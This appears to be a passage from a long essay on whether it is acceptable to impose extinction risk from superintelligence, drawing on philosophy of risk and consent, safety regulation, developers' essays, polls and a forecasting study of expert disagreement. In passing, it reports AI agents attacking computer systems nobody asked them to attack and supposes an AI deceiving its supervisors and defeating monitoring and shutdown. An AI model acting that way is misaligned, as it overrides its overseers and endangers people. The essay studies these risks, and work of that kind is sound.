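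Pettigrew denies that the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk should have a veto. Buchak's rule would forbid imposing a risk on someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object, which he considers excessive. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would refuse the risk. By the same reasoning, a government may approve an AI that a few very cautious people would reject, but not one that a large minority would.

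Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that people want the mountaineers' leader to turn back because it is wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a person may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking how the friend feels about risk, since the worst result is that the friend wins nothing. If they are right, the case against a dangerous launch depends less on how people weigh probabilities than on who agreed to the danger.

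Attitudes to risk raise a further problem when a decision affects future people, because the decision can shape their attitudes as well as their lives. A couple might have a child now, who would face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a secure life and grow up bold. Each child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other child. A world run with the help of AI could also produce bolder or more timid people than a world without it, and it isn't obvious that either group's attitude should guide the choice between the two worlds.

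### Experiments on choosing for oneself and for others

Psychologists have tested whether people are more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found a very small average shift towards taking more risk for others, about a tenth of a standard deviation. With a difference that small, a random person choosing for someone else would take more risk than a random person choosing for themselves only about 53% of the time.

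These averages combine differences that partly cancel out. Batteux and colleagues found that people took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions and more in social ones, such as whether a friend should ask someone out. In decisions about money, people took more risk for others when there was money to gain and less when there was money to lose.

Single experiments don't always fit this pattern. In *Choosing for others changes dissociable computational mechanisms underpinning risky decision-making* (Fareri, Stasiak and Sokol-Hessner, 2022), 29 people made choices involving a stranger and 28 made choices involving a close friend. Participants were more cautious with money when another person was involved. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found more caution for others when people could win money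 and had learned the odds from experience, but no difference when the odds were described to them. The result for described odds is more relevant to extinction, because nobody can learn the odds of extinction from experience.

*The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* used pain instead of money. Participants chose the certain option more often for a stranger than for themselves or their partner, and they became more cautious as the expected pain increased. This suggests that higher stakes might produce more caution, but there is also contrary evidence. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* cites a finding that people are unwilling to put up with mild discomfort to prevent a large but unlikely harm to others. A company asked to delay a profitable product because of a small chance of catastrophe faces much the same choice.

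Small money gambles are weak evidence about an AI launch. Batteux and colleagues note that nearly all the financial studies involve small sums, while medical decisions can change a life. The medical results are the closest match and do show extra caution, but part of it may come from fear of blame. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients because they worry about being sued. In another study they cite, people took more risk when investing for others until the researchers made them accountable. This source of caution may not apply to a launch that risks extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or hold anyone accountable.

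An experiment can show how people choose for others but not how they ought to. If most participants were reckless with other people's money, Buchak could reasonably reply that they were behaving badly.

### A chance that everyone dies or the certainty that some do

A 10% chance that all eight billion people die and a certainty that a random 10% of them die both lead to 800 million expected deaths. Each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases, so someone who cares only about their own survival should be indifferent between the two, however cautious they are.

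The two cases are different for someone who looks at humanity as a whole. The first is a 10% chance that everyone dies, while the second is the certain death of 10% of people. If the value of the world is proportional to the number of survivors, the second case leaves 90% of it. Someone who squares the probability of survival would value the first at 0.9², or 81%, and so consider it as bad as the certain death of 19% of humanity, about 1.5 billion people. This is before counting the future generations that extinction would prevent.

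Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, traces this difference to a choice between two methods. A decision-maker can work out how good the gamble is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Or they can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a single attitude to risk to the totals. The order doesn't matter when gambles are judged by expected value, but it does when they are judged with some aversion to risk.

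The second method can override what everyone wants. Suppose the choice is between a 6% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10%. Each person is safer with the first option. Yet someone who squares probabilities and looks at total survivors would choose the second, because the first scores 0.94², or about 88%, and the second scores 90%. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes this kind of objection to Buchak's approach, arguing that it can go against the unanimous preferences of rational people. The example is less damaging if people care about humanity's survival as well as their own, since they might then prefer the second option themselves.

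Mogensen argues that a decision-maker who wants to respect people's attitudes to risk should use the first method, because people care about the risks they personally face. This weakens the link between Buchak's rule and a special fear of extinction. Respecting each person's caution is a reason to avoid exposing them to a 10% chance of death, but not a reason to consider simultaneous deaths worse than scattered ones.

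The distinction matters for AI because it might prevent scattered deaths but cause simultaneous ones. Jones and Bostrom let people trade a chance of dying from disease for an equal chance of dying from AI. For someone who squares probabilities and looks at the total, a small risk of extinction is worth taking only if AI prevents about twice as many deaths as it causes in expectation. The two methods agree when a launch affects everyone in the same way and people compare it with a baseline that has no uncertainty, so the break-even risks in the table hold under both.

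### When survival could be terrible

Caution usually counts against risking extinction, but Pettigrew shows that it can also count against survival. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows how much weight each future gets when probabilities are squared:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
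| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | 99% | 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

In the worst future, most people suffer for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small elite. Judged by expected value, efforts to prevent extinction are excellent, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one and as good as the miserable one is bad. With squaring, the miserable future gets 2,000 times as much weight as the happy one. Preventing extinction raises the chances of both futures by the same proportion, so a cautious person who accepts these numbers should prefer a higher chance of extinction.

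Raising probabilities to the power of 1.5 is enough to produce this result, and that level of caution isn't extreme. Someone that cautious would value an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species about as much as seeing 35 for certain. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, such as adding up happiness across all possible people, but he is undecided himself.

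The result depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. With squaring, it reverses if the chance of the miserable future is below about 1 in 100 million, a tenth of what Pettigrew assumes. Mogensen also denies that respect for other people's caution can support the result. A person who will exist in only some outcomes has no overall prospect to evaluate, so nobody can say which gamble that person would accept.

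Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even someone who fears a miserable future above all has better options than hastening extinction. Working against permanent tyranny, war and cruelty makes that future less likely without ruling out good futures, and it helps people alive now. Trying to hasten extinction would probably require violence and could leave behind the misery it was meant to prevent.

If Pettigrew's argument is applied to AI, the kind of failure matters as much as its probability. Suppose a launch has an 89% chance of doubling the value of the world, a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of a terrible future worth −50. Its expected value is 1.28, above the baseline of 1. With squaring, the value falls to 0.59, and the 1% chance accounts for most of the drop. But if a lasting tyranny were more likely without AI than with it, the same caution would favour a launch.

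### Official limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators have long set limits on the danger an industry may create for the public. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1%, or about 1 in 2 million a year, to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth.

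American and European rules for large airliners require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft happen, on average, no more than once in a billion hours of flight. Each possible failure has to meet this limit separately, so the total risk can be higher.

These are rates, while Aaronson's 2% is the total risk he would accept once. One way to compare them is to ask how long each official limit would take to add up to 2%:

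| Limit | Rate | Time to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, highest tolerable risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 200 years |
| Britain, broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million a year | 20,000 years |
| US goal for people near a reactor | 1 in 2 million a year | 40,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure of one kind in an airliner | 1 in a billion an hour | 20 million flight hours |

A one-off risk of 2%, spread over 40 remaining years of life, is 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the highest risk that Britain tolerates. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within Britain's upper limit but about 50 times the level it considers broadly acceptable. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% has no time frame, but it would exceed the upper limit unless the risk were spread over more than 500 years.

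These limits concern the risk to one person, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British guidance treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed everyone would be intolerable above about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for such a case. It applies to a single site whose benefits are mostly local, and a technology that helped all of humanity could justify more risk.

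Industrial limits may also be too strict for AI because, unlike a power station, it might help the people it endangers live longer. Doctors accept much higher risks when a treatment protects the same person it endangers. A 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If a successful launch prevented a tenth of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year, it would take 26 years to save that many people, or 51 years for someone who squares probabilities and looks at the total. If the launch brought only cheaper software and higher profits, the limits for power stations and airliners would be a better guide than those for surgery.

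## Who may accept the risk for everyone

The limits for reactors and airliners come from regulators with the legal authority to set them. No such authority has approved the risk from superintelligence. Even a small risk can be wrong to impose. A surgeon who operates on a patient against their will wrongs that patient, even if the operation is safe and useful and the patient recovers fully.

### Consent from eight billion people

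In Häggström's example, a taxi driver wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, and he asks his passengers first. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives the release might endanger. The taxi also holds only four people, and the passengers know that the risk is 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver, although he accepts that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes.

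He finds one earlier case in which people risked everything on the planet. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely. They called further work "highly desirable", but the test went ahead. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. It said this too needed further research, but released the model anyway. The public had no say in either decision, though neither led to disaster.

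In medicine, doctors must explain the risks of a treatment, and the patient may refuse it. Häggström concedes that this rule of informed consent is hard to extend to projects that affect everyone, because technological progress would stop if each person had a veto. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Nobody can opt out of the risk from a superintelligence by moving elsewhere.

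A veto also requires a rule for what happens when people disagree. If a launch needs everyone's consent, one healthy objector can prevent it. A dying patient could equally demand that nobody stop AI research without their consent. They can't both have a veto, and giving it to the objector assumes that leaving things as they are needs no permission.

Häggström therefore asks for less than unanimity. In 2025 he called for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks companies need this consent even if nothing goes wrong, because AI is likely to upset the whole labour market and transform society. He later demanded the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which is a stricter standard because no single country's election could meet it.

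A majority vote avoids the veto problem, but it exposes many people to a danger they rejected. If 60% of the world's people agreed to the risk, 3.2 billion would not have agreed. That 40% is close to the proportion in Pettigrew's climbing example, where he says the leader should turn back if three of the eight climbers are reluctant. About 30% of the world's people are under 18, so others would have to decide for them. Voters would also need to know what they were accepting, which is hard when experts disagree so widely about the risk.

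Häggström calls it paternalism to argue that people misjudge their own interests and would accept Bostrom's gamble if they understood it. He accepts some forms of paternalism, but objects to giving people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom's calculations can't replace a vote on whether to take the risk, though they could help people decide how to vote.

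### A right not to be put at risk

Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Most people would say this wronged the neighbour, even though it caused no injury. The philosopher David McCarthy defended this idea in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), arguing that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them.

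But every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians, and nobody could live normally if each such risk violated a right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights, and found no obvious threshold. One solution he considered was to permit risky acts if those who perform them compensate anyone they harm. This works for car accidents, where drivers carry insurance, but it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

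Hansson offers a different solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, except when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, because most people endangered by cars also travel in them or depend on goods delivered by road.

AI could meet the condition about advantage if success lengthened lives enough to outweigh the risk. The fairness condition is harder to meet because the staff of a few companies impose the risk from superintelligence on everyone else, whereas drivers expose one another to similar risks. Guaranteeing that cures and income reach everyone would make the arrangement fairer, although people would still have had no part in designing it.

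Approval after the fact doesn't settle the matter either. If a launch went well, billions of healthy people might be glad that a company had taken the chance. But the neighbour who slept through the click might also be healthy the next morning, and that wouldn't justify the risk. Approval after the fact also leaves out the people with the strongest objection to a launch, because they are the ones it would have killed.

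### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Under contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every rule that would permit it. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

This approach seems well suited to AI, since the same people may gain and lose. The trouble is that they don't all gain and lose equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has a 10% risk of killing everyone and otherwise brings better medicine:

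| | Years left without a launch | Years left if it succeeds | Expected years with a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 65 | 58.5 |

Some contractualists judge a rule by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. The patient would lose 17 expected years if the launch were banned, while the 20-year-old would lose only 1.5 if it went ahead. The patient has the stronger objection, so on this view the launch should go ahead. That would be true even if only one person in a million were ill and the launch reduced average life expectancy, because these contractualists don't sum the small losses of the healthy.

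Others judge a rule by the harm it might do to someone, and don't discount that harm for being unlikely. The 20-year-old could lose 60 years of life if the launch goes ahead, while the patient could lose at most 19 under a ban. The 20-year-old therefore has the stronger objection, and the launch is wrong even at a risk of one in a million. By the same reasoning, nobody should drive to a restaurant, because the trip might kill a pedestrian and the driver would lose only a meal by staying at home.

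Contractualism therefore gives no single verdict on AI. But the alternatives matter, because an objection to one rule is reasonable only if another rule would treat people better. The 20-year-old could propose medical AI that is too limited to take over the world, or a short wait while safety improves. If either would save most patients, the objection to a ban becomes much weaker, although a patient with one year left may still die during the wait. A company's wish to beat its rivals counts for very little, since nobody could reasonably expect other people to risk death for it.

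### Whether stopping AI also imposes deaths

Supporters of an early launch can make the same complaint about delay, since the people who die each day of ageing and disease never agreed to wait for safer AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

Most moral traditions treat killing as worse than failing to save. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to rescue five people from the tide may pass by one other person who needs help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. If the same difference applies to AI, a company that never builds superintelligence fails to save the sick, while a company whose superintelligence kills everyone is responsible for killing them.

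The comparison is limited because the person on the road in Foot's case gets nothing from the rescue, while with AI everyone both bears the risk and stands to benefit. A government ban also does more than withhold help, because it stops others from helping. Someone who holds back a lifeguard can't claim merely to have let the swimmer drown. But holding back the lifeguard might be right if the rescue boat were likely to explode and kill everyone on the beach.

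Drug approval is a closer comparison. Regulators keep new drugs off the market until trials show they are safe enough, and some patients die waiting. Few people call this killing, though many want faster trials. In the United States, seriously ill people can sometimes take an unapproved drug. Their consent justifies the danger because the drug mainly endangers them, whereas an AI launch could endanger everyone.

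Withholding a benefit is therefore less serious than imposing a harm of the same size, but it still counts. A person who accepts this has to decide how much less serious it is. Suppose people have 40 years left without AI, and each year that a failed launch takes from them counts several times as much as a year that a successful launch adds. The break-even risk then falls as follows:

| Years gained if the launch succeeds | Both count equally | Lost years count 10 times as much | Lost years count 100 times as much |
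|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,360 | 97% | 77% | 25% |

If the weight is 10, the 5% risk that the median researcher gave in 2023 is too high for a gain of 10 or 20 years, but acceptable for Bostrom's 1,400-year lives. Only an absolute ban on imposing deadly risks would rule out the launch regardless of the benefit, and it would also rule out driving. No philosophical argument sets the weight at 10, 100 or any other number.

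### What the developers say in their defence

Amodei has explained more fully than most heads of AI companies why he builds a technology he considers dangerous. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, called stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. He proposed denying those countries advanced chips, so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully.

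By September he was less fatalistic. He called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, joint limits on the pace in democratic countries, and an attempt at worldwide coordination. He wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. In January he had considered a substantial slowdown untenable, and within eight months he was advocating one, which is a reason to doubt other claims that the race can't be stopped.

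Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that careful developers can make the risk very small. He says Anthropic reduces the total risk by setting an example that competitors copy. When new employees join because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down.

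Amodei is right that the risk depends on what developers do. But that doesn't give them the right to impose the remaining risk, just as a taxi driver who has practised jumping drawbridges still needs the passengers' permission to jump one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

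The argument that others would build AI anyway justifies taking part only if taking part makes people safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race and 18% if it joins. Joining then improves everyone's chances, including those of people who never agreed to it. But if the company's arrival makes competitors hurry and raises the risk to 22%, the same reasoning counts against joining. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and nobody has measured whether that effect outweighs the safety gained from a careful company's participation.

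Several companies can use this argument at once. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If each company takes part only because the others do, a binding agreement would remove every company's reason for taking part. The argument then supports seeking such an agreement at least as much as it supports building AI. Amodei's best reply is that China might cheat, so whether chips can be monitored matters more than any company's good intentions.

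Even if joining does lower the risk, some philosophers would deny that this is enough to justify it. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but receives an offer to work on them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the difference between what George does himself and what he fails to prevent others from doing. People who believe in a right not to be put at risk can similarly argue that a careful AI company would violate that right even if a less careful one would otherwise have done so.

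Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But the company itself would make that judgment, and The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that any company should have this power. He points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws can change what is profitable. Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection by proposing legislation that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself, but the companies will continue to set their own pace until such a law passes.

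### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was the colleague whose resignation prompted Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

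According to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. The blogger paddo quotes more of the posts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development shouldn't start "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat, and that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He said people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel they must build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

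Two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate". Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to paddo, this shows that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in control. That is mostly right, but they also disagree about the remedy. Amodei wants a slower pace, while Coxon raised the possibility of a ban.

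Coxon had worked on training models, not on safety, and had spent at most a few months at Anthropic, so his estimate of the danger deserves less weight than a specialist's. But his objection to private companies deciding for everyone doesn't depend on technical expertise, and his former colleagues' agreement makes it harder to reply that the companies see no serious risk.

### Whether people want superintelligence

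Opinion polls give some idea of how a vote might turn out, but they can't replace one. Nearly all of the recent polls are from the United States.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, published a poll of American adults in 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted superhuman or expert-level AI developed "as quickly as possible". The full report (Future of Life Institute, 2025) adds that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

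The survey set no numerical threshold for "safe", so someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction could have chosen the same answer as someone who would accept only one in a billion. The 64% also combines people who would welcome superintelligence under the right conditions with people who never want it.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, contrasting measures for safe deployment with an outright ban and with no rules. It found a majority for safe deployment. In September, however, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. People tend to agree with a single proposal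 that a pollster describes to them, and many choose a middle option when there is one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also favored a middle option, which was to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public First polled Americans online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September, days after Coxon resigned. The results appear in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In the poll, 48% agreed with pausing work on more advanced systems because existing ones are advanced enough, while 31% wanted work to continue because of the benefits. To make AI safer, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead.

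In April 2023, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, according to a poll of 2,444 adults by the research group Rethink Priorities (2023). Support was no higher in September 2026, although people had become far more worried. In 2023, only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, while 63% in the Public First poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The questions differ in wording and time span, so the size of the change is uncertain.

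### Whether people expect more good or more harm

Americans now tend to expect more harm than good from AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. In a Quinnipiac University poll around the same time, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this share had risen 11 points since April 2025.

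In another Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

These answers depend heavily on wording. Annenberg's figure was 17%, but the share of the public that expected a positive effect was more than twice as high in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked about 20 years instead of 10. Two polls in early 2023 differed even more. Monmouth University found that 9% expected more good than harm, and Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, and it offered fewer answers to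 choose from.

### The question that pollsters haven't asked

No pollster seems to have asked what risk of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits of superintelligence. The closest polls measure how large people think the risk is. In a June 2023 poll of 2,407 American adults, also by Rethink Priorities (2023), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. The mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. These estimates don't show whether people would accept the risk, since someone who puts it at 15% may find it intolerable or well worth taking.

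In the Public First results, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and only 48% agreed with a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and still didn't endorse a pause. Some of them may have accepted the risk, but others may have been undecided or expected a pause to fail. A useful question would include the risk, the benefit and the alternative. Pollsters might ask whether people would accept a 1% chance that everyone dies within ten years in exchange for 20 more healthy years, if they could instead wait a decade and face half the risk. They would also have to test different ways of expressing the odds.

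Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a clear answer from them would be far from the majority Häggström wants. People in poorer countries might accept more risk, as Jones's model implies, or they might resent a gamble whose profits go mostly to California. In Britain, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) found that only 21% of adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. Another 40% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to do so.

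## Where the disagreement lies

Well-informed people's estimates of the danger from superintelligence differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which makes it harder for voters to choose whether to build it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 such people together to find out why they disagreed. It asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most of the cruxes had to be questions that events would settle by 2030.

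### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). An article on it, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All eleven had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them. The two groups argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

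They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for a million years. This definition excludes scenarios in which humans lose control of AI but most people survive. A reader of the institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, which he considered about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

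The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the groups still didn't overlap. Little of the small change in the medians came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

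Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, because by the end each side summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. Two well-informed groups can understand each other and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how often debate changes minds in general.

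### Four sources of disagreement

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues instead trace much of the dispute to how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, what goals it will have, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

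The sceptics expected a long gap between AI that beats people at most mental work and AI that no longer needs people. They thought a few important tasks would stay hard to automate for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve slowly and companies to take years to adopt new systems. Concerned participants replied that AI as good as a human researcher would speed up AI research, and that a machine without a body could bribe or blackmail people to act for it. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

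The two groups' disagreement about AI's goals was sharpest over whether AI would kill everyone without a human telling it to. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics argued that an AI could have countless different goals, few of which would require everyone's death. One pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. But humans have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitats, so the comparison is reassuring only if people would survive neglect as well as cockroaches do.

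The sceptics also thought that some people in remote places would survive even a very deadly attack. The institute tested how much this mattered by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with well over a hundredfold for existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the gap, but the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill billions of people.

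Finally, the sceptics expected early warnings and thought governments and companies would act on them. The concerned group thought competition would push developers to take risks. Events since 2023 offer some support to both views. Amodei's call for a slower pace is the kind of response the sceptics predicted, but the companies are still racing.

The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

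| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics expected nearly as much harm as the concerned group, but much later.

How much this difference in timing matters depends on whose lives count. Few people alive today will live past 2100 unless medicine improves enormously, so on a person-affecting view the difference between 7.6% and 35% matters most. For someone who gives future generations full weight, a disaster in 2300 could be almost as bad as one in 2050, and the two groups nearly agree.

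### Trust in long chains of argument

The groups also reasoned differently about events that have never happened. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

A concerned participant, alias Teshi, described two ways of calculating the risk. Sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people list everything that must go right for humanity to survive. If extinction requires six independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If survival instead requires six independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 47%.

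Which method is right depends on how the safeguards work. The sceptics assume that any one of six safeguards can prevent a disaster, so all six have to fail before anyone dies. If humanity needs all six to work, one failure is enough. A system clever enough to deceive its supervisors might also defeat testing, monitoring and the power to switch it off in the same way. If so, multiplying their chances of failure as though they were separate would make the risk look far too small.

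Many sceptics distrusted both calculations. One said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory rests on something like mathematics. The concerned group answered that past experience is a poor guide to a technology with no precedent. Neither side could refute the other with a fact about AI, which helps explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little.

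### What has happened to the cruxes

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely an event was and how they would change their estimate of the risk if it happened.

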